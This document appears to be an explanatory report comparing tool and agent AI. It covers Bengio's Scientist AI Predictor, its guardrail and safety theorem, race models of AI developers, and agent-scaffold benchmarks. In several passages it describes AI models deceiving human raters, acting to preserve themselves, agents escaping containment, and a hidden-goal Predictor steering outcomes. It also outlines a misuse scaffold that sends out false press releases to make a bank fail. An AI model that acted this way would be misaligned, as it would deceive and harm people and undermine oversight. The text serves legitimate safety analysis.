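Defenders have partial answers. The same reading group discussed the view that tools are safer because they are more transparent. Someone running a constraint solver, a program that searches for values meeting a list of conditions, can be fairly sure that no agent will emerge during the search. Today's neural networks, however, are far less transparent than a constraint solver. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* credits Bostrom with observing that oracles are easy to isolate and that some of their answers are easy to check. For example, a person who could never factor a 600-digit number can still check proposed factors by multiplying them together. But the hospital has no such check for its rota.

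### Bengio's account of why agents misbehave

These objections mostly concern what a system is scored on. In September 2026, after a series of serious incidents with AI agents, Bengio attributed the misbehaviour both to the human writing that models first learn to imitate and to the rewards they receive later.

People pursuing goals wrote the text a model is trained on, so the patterns in that text reflect those goals. Self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are common themes in human writing. A model could therefore produce self-protective behaviour before anyone has rewarded it for anything.

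Reinforcement learning adds further goals, and one of them, the approval of human raters, is vague. A model can earn approval by keeping raters in the dark as well as by flattering them. The rewards stop when training ends, but the network goes on behaving as if they were still coming. (Bengio says that he uses words like "seek" as shorthand for this observable pattern, without implying consciousness.)

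This account predicts that misbehaviour will get worse as models improve, because a larger model trained for longer is better at finding actions that achieve its goals. It also predicts that agents with overlapping goals will communicate and work together.

Bengio offers all of this as hypotheses and does not say how much each cause contributes, though the remedy depends on it. If reinforcement learning were the whole problem, developers could get a safe predictor by stopping after the imitation stage. If imitation also contributes much, they would have to change both stages, as Scientist AI does.

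### From the 2025 proposal to the 2026 Predictor

The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues contained no equations. It described a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Researchers could use the system to choose experiments, check the actions of AI agents, and study how to build more capable AI safely. The system's training objective would have a single best solution, so more computing power should bring it closer to that solution. Bengio and colleagues contrasted this with current models, which appeared to become more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power.

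*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the proposal into definitions, requirements and proofs. Its Predictor receives a statement and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. It keeps no memory between questions. The scaffold around it selects what to ask and what to release. The arguments concern a design rather than a working product, since LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

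The first step is to rewrite the training text so that most sentences become records of who said what and when. A claim from a flat Earth web page, for example, is prefixed with "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025". Even "Hello!" becomes a record that a particular person said hello. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements enter the data as plain facts.

A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose a new headache pill has a 50% chance of working. If it works, 90% of its reviews praise it. If it doesn't, 60% still do, because the seller pays for some of them. After one favourable review, the two relevant probabilities are:

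```
pill works:                0.5*0.9 / (0.5*0.9 + 0.5*0.6)  =  0.60
next review is favourable: 0.60*0.9 + 0.40*0.6            =  0.78
```

A model that imitates reviews would praise the pill 78% of the time. The Predictor is supposed to distinguish whether a review would praise the pill from whether the pill works, and to give a 60% probability that it works.

The 60% is a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probability that results from updating an initial estimate on evidence. The Predictor is supposed to do this for every statement at once. It starts from a prior, *P*₀, which spreads probability over possible causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions. The posterior for a statement *y* in context *x*, given a dataset *D*, is then:

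```
P(y | x)  =  P0(y | x, D)
```

No computer can calculate this exactly for the whole world, so a neural network, *Q*, learns to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call *Q* honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the types of model considered and the data, though an honest answer can still be wrong.

Almost all the data consists of claims, so the Predictor could end up learning only who says what. To prevent this, a second trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for each record. For every claim *X* in the data, the proposals must include "*X* is true", and the Predictor must assign that statement a probability. If a chemical is toxic, that one fact should explain a laboratory report, a warning label and a news story more simply than three separate accounts of why people wrote them. Bengio and colleagues present this as an assumption that needs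 testing. A popular error can also explain many claims at once if everyone copied the same textbook, and the Predictor would have to infer the copying from the sources and dates.

Their guarantees also rely on training with recast data from the start, so a developer could not get them by starting from an existing language model, such as the one behind a current chatbot.

### Training that ignores effects

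The Predictor learns from a fixed set of records. Its developers may train it to predict the consequences of actions, including its own answers, but no part of training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its answers would cause. A developer who released two saved versions and kept the one with the better forecasts would also break this rule, because a version can improve its forecasts by influencing events. The developer may add the outcomes to the data for a later training run, as ordinary records.

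Bengio and colleagues exclude any process in which the results of deployment shape the selection of future Predictors. Under that wording, a company could not use customers' dislike of a version's answers as a reason to replace it, although companies normally improve products this way.

They also give a mathematical version of the rule. In their example, a marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. The chance that it moves right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, and a Predictor with a hidden goal could steer the marker to +5 by forecasting that a move to the right is likely until it got there. The mathematical version requires that swapping left and right everywhere also swaps the forecasts. At 0 the two sides are mirror images, so the forecast has to be exactly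 50%, and a Predictor that steers toward +5 fails this requirement.

However, a Predictor that always pushes the marker back to 0 passes, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which the paper does not analyse. The condition applies to the training process, and Bengio and colleagues concede that it is hard to certify by observing a system's behaviour.

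### Predictions that make themselves true

Some forecasts affect the outcomes they predict. Suppose depositors read a published estimate of the chance that their bank will fail this month. If the estimate is below 20%, they stay calm and the true chance is 5%. If it is 20% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance is 99%.

| Published forecast | True chance after publication | Correct? |
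|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Yes |
| 50% | 99% | No |
| 99% | 99% | Yes |

Forecasts of a 5% and a 99% chance that the bank fails would both be correct, but the 99% forecast would itself ruin the bank. A system rewarded for accuracy after the event would do better by giving that forecast. A common penalty for forecasts is the squared error, which averages *p*(1 − *p*) for a correct forecast *p*. That is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and only 0.0099 for the 99% forecast, because the outcome is more certain. A reward that depends on the outcome is therefore enough to favor the ruinous forecast, even if the system has no malice.

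The 2025 proposal's simple solution was to have the system predict what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no influence. This removes the incentive to influence the outcome, but the forecast can be wrong once people read it. For example, if a road has an 80% chance of a jam when nobody gets a warning, publishing that forecast may send drivers elsewhere and leave the road clear.

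The 2026 design instead treats publication as an event with effects of its own. It looks for a forecast *q* that the Predictor would still give after taking publication into account:

```
q  =  Q(bank fails | the system publishes q)
```

For the bank, both 5% and 99% satisfy this equation. The scaffold then chooses between them using written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm. Sometimes no forecast satisfies the equation. If the warning cuts the chance of a jam to 10% whenever the forecast is at least 50%, every forecast is wrong. The scaffold can then release the forecast with the smallest error, which here is just under 50%.

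Choosing the 5% forecast is still a decision about what happens to the bank. The design puts that decision in code that an outsider can read, instead of leaving it hidden in the network.

### The guardrail

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm is if the answer goes out, and how likely it is if the answer does not. People choose the harm, *H*, and describe it in ordinary language. The comparison uses log-odds, written logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which register a doubling of a small risk as a large change:

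```
increase  =  logit Q(H | answer released) - logit Q(H | answer withheld)
withhold the answer if increase >= alpha
```

Suppose the threshold, alpha, is 0.5 and the harm has a 1% chance of occurring if the system gives no answer. The scaffold releases an answer that raises the chance to 1.2%, because the log-odds increase by only about 0.18, but withholds one that raises it to 2%, because they increase by about 0.70.

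The rule treats silence as the safe option, but withholding a flood warning could be the most dangerous choice available. Yudkowsky's music collection example also applies here, because a guardrail that checks for deaths and financial losses will pass a plan that deletes everybody's music. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that could withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that theirs can be imperfect because nothing in the Predictor's training searches for gaps in it. But a user who asks the system to rank thousands of plans would be searching for gaps, even if unintentionally.

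### What the theorem bounds

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so it lets dangerous answers through if the Predictor consistently underestimates that harm. The safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces such a Predictor.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail, over its whole period of use, would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a set amount compared with never answering. They judge this by the ideal posterior. They then sort all possible Predictors into loss bands, so that the Predictors in each band are about equally far from that posterior overall. The theorem is:

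```
probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor  <=  C_bad * R_shell
```

*R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes them at most a thousand times more common, the bound is one in a million. If that factor is instead a billion, the bound is 1, which is uninformative.

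The proof is that in every band, the share of dangerous Predictors after training is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell, so the average over all bands cannot be higher. The paper acknowledges that this is just algebra once one grants that *C*_bad exists. Whether the theorem is reassuring depends on the values of *C*_bad and *R*_shell, and nobody can compute either one directly.

### Why the assumptions may fail

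The case for a small *R*_shell is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies for each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

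Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative, and their theorem does not assume that errors are independent. But errors often share a cause. A Predictor that learned to treat emotional dependence on a chatbot as harmless could make all 10,000 errors because of that one mistake. If 1% of Predictors made this mistake, close to 1% would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues allow for this possibility: their rarity estimate can break down when harmful errors correspond to changes to the network that barely affect the loss.

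*C*_bad should be small because training never rewards a Predictor for its effects, and so gives it no direct incentive to be dangerous. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident, because it favours networks that are easy to reach and improve, and those might be dangerous more often. A network might also develop an internal goal-directed search process because that helps it predict goal-directed people. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would either show up in the Explainer's statements or cause coordinated errors, which training penalises. They admit that this argument has a gap, because a network may contain beliefs that it never puts into words. Researchers call getting a model to report such beliefs "eliciting latent knowledge", and the paper solves only part of this problem.

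Experiments could more easily provide evidence against the assumptions than for them. Researchers could train many Predictors, attack them, and look for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would show that *R*_shell is not small, but finding none would not show that it is small, since the dangerous ones could be too rare or too well hidden for the search to find. The bands that matter most are also those of very accurate Predictors, which random settings almost never produce.

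A further assumption is that many individually acceptable answers do not add up to an unacceptable risk. With the threshold at 0.5, the guardrail would release an answer that raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05. If the increases from 100 such answers added up, the log-odds would rise by 5, enough to take a 1% risk to about 60%. According to the paper, anyone who deploys the system must check for this separately, for instance by setting a total risk budget.

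Readers who doubt that *C*_bad is small can still use a weaker result. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor would match the ideal posterior, so its safety would depend only on whether the guardrail is adequate when the estimates are ideal. This result does not apply to the imperfect Predictors that a real company would have.

### From a design question to an enforcement question

Bengio and colleagues' theorem excludes misuse of an honest Predictor, deliberately corrupted data, and interactions among Predictors. It also excludes honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power. Even the ideal posterior will miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it.

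The paper gives requirements for an algorithm that recasts text, but not a finished algorithm. Someone would still have to build software that sorts an enormous body of writing into facts and claims and rarely confuses the two. If the software recorded a company's press releases as measurements, for example, the Predictor would treat advertising as evidence equal to laboratory results.

The design also does not stop anyone from building the Predictor into an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on it to answer the objection that agents would outcompete a pure predictor. Any agency a task requires can go into the scaffold, where people can inspect it. The whole system may then be an agent even though the Predictor is not.

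Someone who wanted the bank to fail could write such a scaffold in an afternoon. It would generate a thousand false press releases, use the Predictor to estimate how likely the bank is to fail after each one, and send out the release with the highest estimate. This would work even if the Predictor has no goals and every answer it gives is honest. A guardrail might block the plan, but it is separate code, so anyone with a copy of the trained network can run the network without it. Developers cannot easily train this ability away, because the guardrail also depends on accurate predictions of what actions will cause, and improving those predictions would improve both the guardrail and the planning.

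Anyone with the network could also continue its training and reward it for completing tasks. At that point the theorem would no longer apply.

Even a flawless proof would therefore cover only developers who follow the training rule and deployers who keep the guardrail in place. Somebody would have to control who can copy the network, check the scaffolds that people build around it, and confirm that no developer had selected a version for its effects. Confirming this would require access to the developer's training records and release decisions, because the Predictor's answers alone might look the same whether or not such selection had occurred. None of these requirements would bind a developer who preferred to train an ordinary agent, unless a law or an agreement imposed them.

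## Economic and game-theoretic arguments that agents displace tools

A developer that follows the training rule for Scientist AI, or keeps a person between its model and the world, is at a disadvantage if its rivals do neither. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is the best-known account of this disadvantage. Branwen argues that agents act better than tools, so businesses and armies will prefer them. He also argues that agents learn and reason better, because they can choose their own data, computation and experiments. If he is right about learning, a company that sticks to tools loses more than speed and convenience, because its models also become less intelligent than its rivals' models.

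### Why agents act better

People usually want a result, and advice is only a means to it. In Branwen's example, drivers would rather arrive without driving than receive good directions. Advice also takes time to act on, because somebody has to read it and decide. This limits the gains from better AI. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts come to take up most of the time.

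Suppose an AI system needs 1 minute to prepare each step of a task and a person needs 10 minutes to approve it.

| Arrangement | AI | Approval | Minutes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| AI ten times faster | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Original AI, no approval | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Faster AI, no approval | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Suppose an AI takes one minute per step and a person takes ten minutes to approve each step. Making the AI ten times faster would save about 8% of the total time, while removing approval would make the original system eleven times as fast. The incentive to remove approval grows as models get faster, because approval slows the original AI by a factor of 11 and the faster one by a factor of 101. A company could compromise by having the person review ten steps at once in ten minutes, which would cut the average to two minutes per step but leave the reviewer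 one minute for each step instead of ten.

Approval is worthwhile if it prevents more loss than the delay causes. Suppose it catches one serious mistake in every 200 steps. If each mistake would take 8 hours to repair, skipping approval saves 10 minutes per step but adds an average of 2.4 minutes of repair work. If each would take 100 hours, skipping approval adds an average of 30 minutes per step, so a sensible company keeps it. However, the company counts only its own losses. When most of the damage would fall on other people, it may drop approval even though society would be better off if it didn't.

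Human involvement can also make results worse. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human errors, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games. Chess is an unusually favorable example for this argument, though, because people can test a program over thousands of games with clear results. Few companies could test a business strategy that way before letting an AI system carry it out.

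YouTube is a commercial example. According to Branwen, it had a system that predicted the next video a user would watch, and replaced it with one trained by reinforcement learning, which accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. The project's lead author called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. Both systems only display suggestions, so a rule about execution would not have affected this kind of competition, but a rule about training could have covered the new system.

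### Why agents might also learn better

Choosing what to observe can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the dose at which a chemical becomes toxic, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 units, and each test shows only whether one dose is toxic. With randomly chosen doses, it would need roughly a thousand tests to locate the threshold to within about one unit. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, ten tests are enough, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Branwen cites theoretical results of this kind for machine learning, where an algorithm can choose the examples it would learn most from.

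His best-known case is the Go program AlphaGo. It first learned to predict moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it reached positions that no human game contained. Go programs trained only on human games can fail against a strategy so bad that no person would try it, because the records don't show how to respond.

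But much of Branwen's evidence concerns "actions" that happen inside the computer. He includes attention mechanisms, which let a network focus on parts of its input, and methods for deciding how long to compute or how quickly to adjust a network during training. A tool can have all of these and still leave every outside action to people. Even AlphaGo's games against itself took place in a simulation. A ban on acting on the outside world would therefore sacrifice little of this advantage, while a ban on all reinforcement learning would sacrifice a lot.

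The Predictor designed by Bengio and colleagues is more restricted than most tools because its developers cannot let the results of its answers influence its training. It could still suggest an experiment for people to run, and they could add the result to the next dataset. In the toxicity example, it would also need about ten tests, but it would have to wait for people between tests.

### Can an agent always imitate a tool?

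Branwen offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to only communicate, which makes it a tool, so it can match the best tool when acting doesn't help and do better when it does. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and must plan far enough ahead to benefit from its exploration.

The proof compares the best possible systems, but developers have to use whatever their training finds. Having more available actions gives an agent more ways to go wrong during learning, and Branwen accepts that agents can be harder to build and need more computation to train. The result also depends on how one measures performance. If the score for a booking agent counts tickets booked and ignores rare cases of fraud, the agent with the best score could be a bad choice.

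The greater safety problem is that an agent imitating a tool still chooses what to communicate. If training rewarded it for results, it may choose its words for their effects on readers. The training rule of Bengio and colleagues is meant to prevent this. The proof shows that an agent can match a tool's performance, but not that people could trust it equally. Some buyers, such as hospitals, might pay extra for a tool they could trust more, but only if they could tell it apart from an agent.

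Companies can also turn a tool into something like an agent without meaning to. Branwen suspects that Google constantly tests variants of Google Maps on its users to increase usage. Drivers follow the directions, traffic changes, and Google collects data on both. He calls the result a "secret agent" because Google selects the program for its effects, even though the program only displays routes. This is speculation about Google, but testing variants on users is an ordinary way to improve a product.

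### General capability from many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) disputes the idea that competition must lead to one general agent. Customers want particular services, such as translating a book or designing a spacecraft, and no single service needs every skill. In his model, "comprehensive AI services", general capability comes from a large collection of bounded services, including services that develop new ones. For example, an engineering service could turn a client's request into a specification, generate and test designs, and present the best ones. Each component would have a limited task and limited resources, and none would need to improve itself or pursue goals in the wider world.

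Scott Alexander illustrates the idea in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* with a superintelligent version of Google Translate. It would handle multilingual puns better than any person but would still be a translation app with no reason to take over the world.

Drexler also responds to the approval bottleneck, arguing that people can guide and monitor a process without taking part in each step. A manager who spends 10 minutes setting the objectives for a 500-step job adds an average of 1.2 seconds per step. In basic AI research, he argues, a fast automated loop need not affect the outside world until someone applies its results, so people can check it from outside. This relies on the loop staying closed, and Bengio's account of agents escaping their containment in 2026 is a reason to doubt that it will.

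Among decisions with direct effects, Drexler distinguishes tactical from strategic ones. He expects AI systems to control missile defence and financial trading, where speed matters. Strategic decisions allow more time, and an AI system that can make an excellent decision can also offer people several excellent options, so he expects senior decision-makers to keep authority over them. This is plausible for a nuclear strategy that a government revises over decades, but less helpful for the ordinary work in between, where a company may face thousands of decisions a day that are too small for a director's attention.

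Drexler's services include task-focused agents, and a service that drives a car acts on the world, so his argument is not a defence of tool AI. He argues that nobody needs an agent with unlimited scope, which leaves plenty of demand for bounded agents. He also concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents, that advanced services would make such agents easier to build, and that somebody will probably build them "unless actively prevented".

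Alexander was unsure whether services could remain separate from agency. Planning a defence against a nuclear attack, for instance, requires general knowledge, and there are few past examples to learn from. Training a system in simulated worlds might give it agent-like drives before it became a reliable service. He also thought there would eventually be pressure to build agents if they were more effective, and he did not understand why Drexler disagreed.

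In 2019, Alexander pointed out that translation and Go used separate AI systems. A single general-purpose model can now translate, write programs and plan trips, which weakens the prediction that capabilities would stay in separate systems. Product builders can still put such a model inside a narrow scaffold. Drexler's more recent AI Prospects essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, emphasizes this approach of steering very capable AI through structured workflows without autonomous agents.

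### What people would give up by waiting

In *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human, Aguirre argues that tool AI can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". He writes that better nuclear physics doesn't require an artificial nuclear physicist, because human ones already exist and could use better tools. He would permit some autonomous systems, such as a bot that bids in auctions, but exclude those that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. His "tools" therefore include some systems that other definitions call agents.

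Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But if general agents turn out to offer a huge extra benefit, people can build them later, once they know how to do it safely. A catastrophe would be permanent, while a delayed benefit could still reach nearly everyone, except people who die of a disease before its cure arrives. He does not calculate how much benefit tools would provide, so "almost everything" is a judgement based on examples.

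Aguirre and Branwen could both be right. Aguirre compares everybody waiting with everybody rushing. Branwen considers what a single company gains by building an agent, whatever the others do. Even if every company preferred that all of them wait, each might fear being the only one to wait.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned that fear into a mathematical model. Their model covers safety precautions in general, and a developer's decision to keep its AI non-agentic can count as one if it slows the developer down. The model has five variables:

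- *n* is the number of teams trying to build the first powerful AI.
- *c* is a team's capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *μ*.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking.
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. With *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

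An equilibrium is a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is *ε* extra risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. At equilibrium, the gain equals the cost:

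```
s*e/mu  =  1/n
s       =  mu/(e*n)          (or 1, if this is above 1)
risk    =  1 - mu/(e*n)      (or 0)
```

When every team knows every capability, the leader's choice of safety level, *s*, depends on its capability advantage over the runner-up, *Δ*. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety level to just below *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it gets a payoff of (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as *Δ*/*e* without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With enmity at 1, a narrow lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% risk of disaster.

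The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks when *μ* = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With capability weighted at *μ* = 4 and enmity at *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% for two teams to 4.0% for five, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

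Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks. Knowing every team's capability can still be safer than knowing only one's own when both *μ* and *e* are low.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to cases where the winner has promised to share its gains. A rival then has less to lose by coming second, which should have much the same effect as lower enmity.

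The model leaves out much of what a restriction on agents would involve. Each team chooses its safety level once, so nobody can respond to a rival's choice. No government inspects anyone or punishes violations. Precautions never attract customers. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, so it excludes the hundreds of groups that build agents on other companies' AI models. The percentages are useful for seeing which changes raise or lower the danger, but not as forecasts.

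### When competitors can respond

Some of these results change when firms can respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, *g*, of full speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

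Starting level with safety, the firms do at least as well by keeping pace with it as by racing if:

```
effective disaster rate  >=  (1 - g) * (a - b)
```

Here *a* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *b* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. If *g* is 0.4 and full-speed progress by both firms would raise profits by 5% a year, the threshold is 0.6 × 0.05, or 3% a year.

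Firms may not hold back even when all of them would benefit from doing so. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only equilibrium when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, so two firms can remain stuck in a race that neither prefers. This can happen even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives payoffs for a simpler game with the same pattern. Each player develops AI either safely or unsafely, and a player who develops it unsafely loses all their winnings with probability *p*.

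| Player's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − *p*) | 68 × (1 − *p*) |

If *p* is 0.7, unsafe development earns 36.5 against a safe rival and 20.4 against an unsafe one, and a developer's best response is to match its rival's choice. Mutual unsafe development is the only stable outcome when *p* is below about 0.515, and mutual safe development is the only one when *p* is above about 0.921.

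By contrast, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the race between states as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the rival does. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula omits shared disasters, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and loss of control a later one. Leaders who gave the later danger more weight would face a different game. If they would then match a rival's restraint, credible evidence that others are complying could be enough to sustain it. In a prisoner's dilemma, enforcement would also require penalties or rewards.

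Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information, finding that transparency helps sustain restraint. If firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, cheating becomes more attractive, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The 2013 model leaves out this benefit of transparency because each team chooses its safety level once, so nobody can reward restraint or retaliate later.

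### Why the number of developers matters

Even a restriction that nearly everyone obeys can fail if enough developers are subject to it. Suppose each of *N* developers complies with probability 0.99, and their decisions are independent:

```
chance of at least one violation  =  1 - 0.99^N
```

| Developers | At least one violation | Average number of violators |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.3 |
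| 600 | 99.8% | 6 |

Reducing the risk of at least one violation among 600 developers to 5% would require each developer to have only about a one in 11,700 chance of breaking the rule. The risk also grows over time. If each developer has a 99% chance of complying in any given year, five developers have about a 39% chance of at least one violation in ten years.

Independence is a strong assumption, because developers face the same laws, investors and rivals. If they all comply or all cheat together, the chance of any violation is only 1% however many developers there are, but a violation then means that the whole restriction has collapsed. If no two developers ever cheat in the same circumstances, their individual chances add up. For 30 developers who each have a 1% chance of cheating, the chance of any violation could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 30%. The race models suggest that violations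 would tend to cluster, since one developer's cheating gives the others a reason to follow.

Whether a single violation matters depends on what the violator can do. If the danger is fraud by booking agents, six violators among 600 might do about 1% of the damage that 600 would, and a regulator could call the rule a success. If one very capable agent could cause an irreversible catastrophe, or give its owner a lead that nobody could challenge, the chance of even one violation matters most. A violation by any of the few developers who train the most capable models could have such consequences.

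Drexler thinks a lone dangerous agent would be less threatening in a world that already had advanced AI services for detecting and containing it. Those defences would have to work quickly, but if a person had to approve each step, as in the earlier example, the defenders would need 11 minutes for a step that an equally fast attacking agent completed in one minute. Drexler expects AI systems to handle such rapid responses themselves, so a restriction on agents might need to exempt agents that help enforce it.

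## Experiments on making agents from models and on what agency adds

Researchers can test some of Branwen's claims about the advantages of agents by running the same model with and without software tools, or inside two different scaffolds. The results are also relevant to where a restriction should apply. Regulators could concentrate on product builders if most of an agent's ability comes from its scaffold, but they would have to regulate the few companies that train models if it comes from the model.

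### How much code an agent needs

*ReAct* (2022) introduced an early version of the loop that booked the trip to Lisbon. Besides requests for actions, the model can output written reasoning, whose only effect is to add to the text the model receives next. The method worked, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that its success depended mainly on how closely the worked examples given to the model resembled the new task. Even replacing words with synonyms could affect performance.

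A free program called mini-SWE-agent, which repairs faults in software, still uses this loop. Its only software tool is a command line:

```
history = instructions + description of the fault
repeat:
    reply   = model(history)
    stop if the reply marks the job as finished
    result  = run the command in the reply
    history = history + reply + result
```

Suppose a booking website rejects 29 February as a date. The model's first command might search the code for the function that checks dates, the second might change a line in that function, and the third might run the website's tests. If a test fails, the error message becomes part of the next input. According to the project's own description, *mini-swe-agent*, every command runs independently. Only the growing history and any changes to files connect one step to the next.

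Anyone can copy the mini-swe-agent program, whatever its length. LiteLLM's *mini-swe-agent* page lists 100 lines of Python, while Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, gives about 9,000. The lower figure presumably covers only the core loop.

This small program performs very well with a good model. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard covers 500 real bugs in public software projects, and 84 of its 88 entries use mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 5 fixed 97.0% of the bugs, and the weakest model, Command A, fixed 7.8%. GPT-5.6 Luna fixed 93.0% for four cents per bug. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because the scores are so close to the maximum.

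Two models also ran in commercial scaffolds, which are far more elaborate:

| Model | Scaffold | Faults repaired | Cost per fault | Time per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |
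| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 | 6 min 50 s |

The commercial scaffolds were cheaper and faster but repaired slightly fewer faults. The jobs are fairly short, however. In Vals AI's difficulty bands, 455 of the 500 fall under an hour and only three exceed four hours. Each job also has tests that show whether the repair worked, and most office work has no such tests.

On other tasks, the scaffold matters a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the aim by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra's scores in two scaffolds. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model writes for later use. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the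 standard scaffold and 98.6% in the other. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

The available moves in the games were the same, so the difference came from memory. OpenAI designed that memory feature, and ARC Prize could not read the reasoning it preserved. A model developer could therefore weaken some homemade agents by withdrawing such a feature, although anyone running an open-weight model could rebuild it.

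ARC Prize also tried a third scaffold, in which Astra could run its own code. For one maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and check its predictions against what happened. A rule listing what a product builder may put in a scaffold would miss components like these, because the model writes them while the agent is running.

### What software tools add to the same model

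Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. R&D World (2026) collected developers' published results for models tested both with and without software tools. The last column is calculated from those results.

| Model | Without software tools | With software tools | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 18% |
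| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 18% |

Software tools helped every model, but a better model helped more. Mythos 5 without software tools scored higher than GPT-5.5 with them.

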